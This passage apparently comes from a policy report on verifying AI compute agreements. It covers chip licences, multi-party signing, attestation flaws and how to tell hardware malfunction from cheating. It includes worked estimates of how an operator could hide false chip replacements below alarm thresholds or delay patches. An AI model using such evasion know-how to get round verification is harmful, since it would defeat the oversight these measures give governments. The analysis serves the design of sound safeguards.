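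The think tank CNAS (2024) says a licence should lapse if the owner obtained the chip in breach of export controls or if the user refuses verification that the law requires. Licences would also affect chips in secret data centres that inspectors have never found. They could work even against an owner who doesn't fear being caught, whereas detection alone can't. A tamper-responding enclosure can also disable a chip, but only when someone attacks the enclosure.

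The longer a licence lasts, the longer a violation can continue after the authority refuses to renew it. If all the chips at Gloria Z's 10,000-GPU site had new seven-day licences when the authority refused further renewals, they could still perform 6 × 10^24 operations, six times the proposed treaty threshold. A hidden run on 1% of the GPUs would reach only 6% of the threshold in that time. Weekly licences would be adequate against a slow, hidden run, but not against an owner who openly broke the agreement and used the whole site. Shorter licences would help, but they'd also make honest owners more vulnerable to interruptions.

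### Objections to automatic disabling

A licensing system creates new targets for sabotage. Petrie notes that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the licensing key would permanently stop the chips from working, and one who stole the key could license any chip. Petrie's proposed safeguards include keeping backups in several countries and using different keys for different batches of chips.

Accidents could do similar damage. A flaw in the security circuits could block lawful work, and a network failure could stop licences from arriving. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or even couriers as a fallback. In this design, a power cut also resets every chip's allowance to zero. After a fleet-wide failure like those described in *Beam Model Technical Report*, no chip could resume work until the authority had sent it a new licence.

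The most serious objection is political. Whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's AI industry, perhaps during a dispute that had nothing to do with AI. Few governments would accept that from a rival. The usual reply is to require approval from several parties. If n governments hold keys and a licence needs k signatures, then k governments can license a violator and n − k + 1 can shut down someone's chips by refusing to sign. With five governments:

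| Signatures required | Governments needed to license a violator | Governments needed to block a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Three out of five looks like a sensible balance. Two rivals alone can't achieve it, because either each can license itself or each can shut down the other. They would need to include other countries that both trust, and those countries might be pressured to take sides.

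Two proposals would reduce what is at stake. Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline of uses that chips could continue after a licence expires, such as working in small clusters or running programs already approved as safe. An owner would then lose only the ability to do large-scale work. However, a loophole in the baseline would be hard to close later, because nobody could force owners to update it. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the verifier has no veto. A few known chips belonging to the owner's side issue the licences, and the verifier monitors all communication with them. A secret data centre would have to ask one of these chips for licences, and the verifier would see the request.

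This last version seems the easiest for rivals to accept when verifying each other, since it reveals a violation without giving anyone a means of attack. Export control is different because the seller can already refuse a sale, and a licence extends that power past delivery.

### Flaws found after installation

Sometimes the problem is a flaw in every chip of a certain model. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments and roots of trust, or about one a week. The remedy depends on where the flaw is:

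| Location of the flaw | Remedy | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers, operating system or updatable firmware | Install a patch and stop accepting the old version's measurements | Machines stay exposed until the operator installs it |
| One chip's attestation key | Revoke it, and certify a new one if the secret beneath it is safe | Earlier reports are doubtful |
| The secret from which a chip's keys are derived | Stop accepting that chip's keys | A whole model may be affected, as with AMD's Milan |
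| Permanent boot code | None for existing chips | Owners have to replace or guard the chips |
| Memory-encryption hardware | None for existing chips | Owners have to replace or guard the processors |

Even a patch takes planning, because every server has to restart and the verifier has to accept both the old and new measurements during the rollout. That might take ten days if the operator updates a tenth of the fleet each day. A dishonest operator would patch the most useful machines last. Petrie and colleagues propose that their guarantee processor block the AI chip unless it receives regular firmware updates, for example every three months. This would limit the delay, but it would also give more power to whoever signs the updates.

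Replacing chips with permanent flaws may be too expensive. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion. The verifier would probably keep accepting the flawed chips' attestations as weak evidence and rely more on guards, cameras and measurements from outside.

Baker and colleagues note that AI tools may help people find vulnerabilities like these. They also think progress in AI could make formal verification cheaper and more widely usable. Formal verification means proving mathematically that code has a stated property, so it can be used to rule out such flaws. These proofs have traditionally taken a great deal of labour, and seL4, the first industrial-strength operating system to have one, appeared only in 2009.

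Attestation firmware should be a good candidate for this treatment, because it does a narrow job and can be fairly short. Baker and colleagues would also like proofs for the hypervisor and operating system underneath, and note that some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines of code. But a proof covers only the properties someone chose to state and depends on assumptions about the hardware. A proof of the firmware in AMD's security processor, for example, would probably have missed Fabricked, which broke such an assumption.

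Much of NVIDIA's firmware is also proprietary, so outsiders can't easily prove anything about its source code, while attackers can still look for flaws in the compiled version. Finding flaws in permanent boot code faster helps defenders fix chips that are still being designed, but it mostly helps attackers once the chips are in use. Existing attestation hardware may therefore become less trustworthy over the next few years, even as newer hardware improves.

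### Telling malfunction from cheating

Cankaya calls the remaining difficulty the attribution problem. A hash that fails to match doesn't show whether the cause was an attempt to cheat, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray or a mistake in the checking software. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system beforehand to learn its typical false alarms, and to agree on a series of investigative steps that always ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. Cankaya leaves open what those steps should be.

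Failure statistics would be a useful first check for false replacements. A fleet with 14 replacements a day should have about 420 in a 30-day month. If failures were independent, the standard deviation would be about √420, or 20, so an alarm set three standard deviations above the average would be triggered at about 480. An owner could hide some 60 false replacements a month without triggering it, or over 700 a year. Checking the yearly total as well would cut this to about 210 a year.

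This works only if both sides know the honest rate, and the published rates differ by more than a factor of ten. The parties would do better to measure it on the same model of chip at a site they both watch. Real failures also cluster, which makes the monthly total less predictable. At Lablup's site, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job.

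Clustering can still help identify the cause. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent corruption to seven servers, although some of the investigations took days. A defective GPU should keep producing errors when inspectors test it on their own bench, whereas a cosmic ray strikes only once. Such strikes are also rare. On the highest figure that Baker and colleagues cite, they would cause a memory error about once every two weeks in a fleet of 100,000, so an operator who blamed cosmic rays every day would not be believable. But a cheater could damage a chip on purpose to support a false explanation, so a genuine defect doesn't prove innocence.

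Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings, in increasing order of severity:

- The verifier asks for an explanation, preferably through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control.
- It investigates the suspicious site or activity more closely, for example by sampling more chips there.
- It uses methods that the agreement doesn't normally allow. Tests might reveal more than a pass or fail, and more people might see the owner's records and eventually the code.
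- In an extreme case, it demands that the owner switch off some or all of the clusters during the investigation.
- The other parties impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, so that an owner can't build up a large violation from many small, doubtful ones.

An honest owner would find the early steps a nuisance, which gives it a reason to maintain its equipment and keep good records. The later steps are a heavy burden on an innocent party, so the agreement should state in advance what evidence justifies each one. It also needs deadlines, because otherwise a covert adversary could respond to every question by asking for more time. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume a violation if a state refuses to cooperate. An AI agreement could make the refusal itself a breach, so that the other parties could act without first proving what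 had happened inside the chip.
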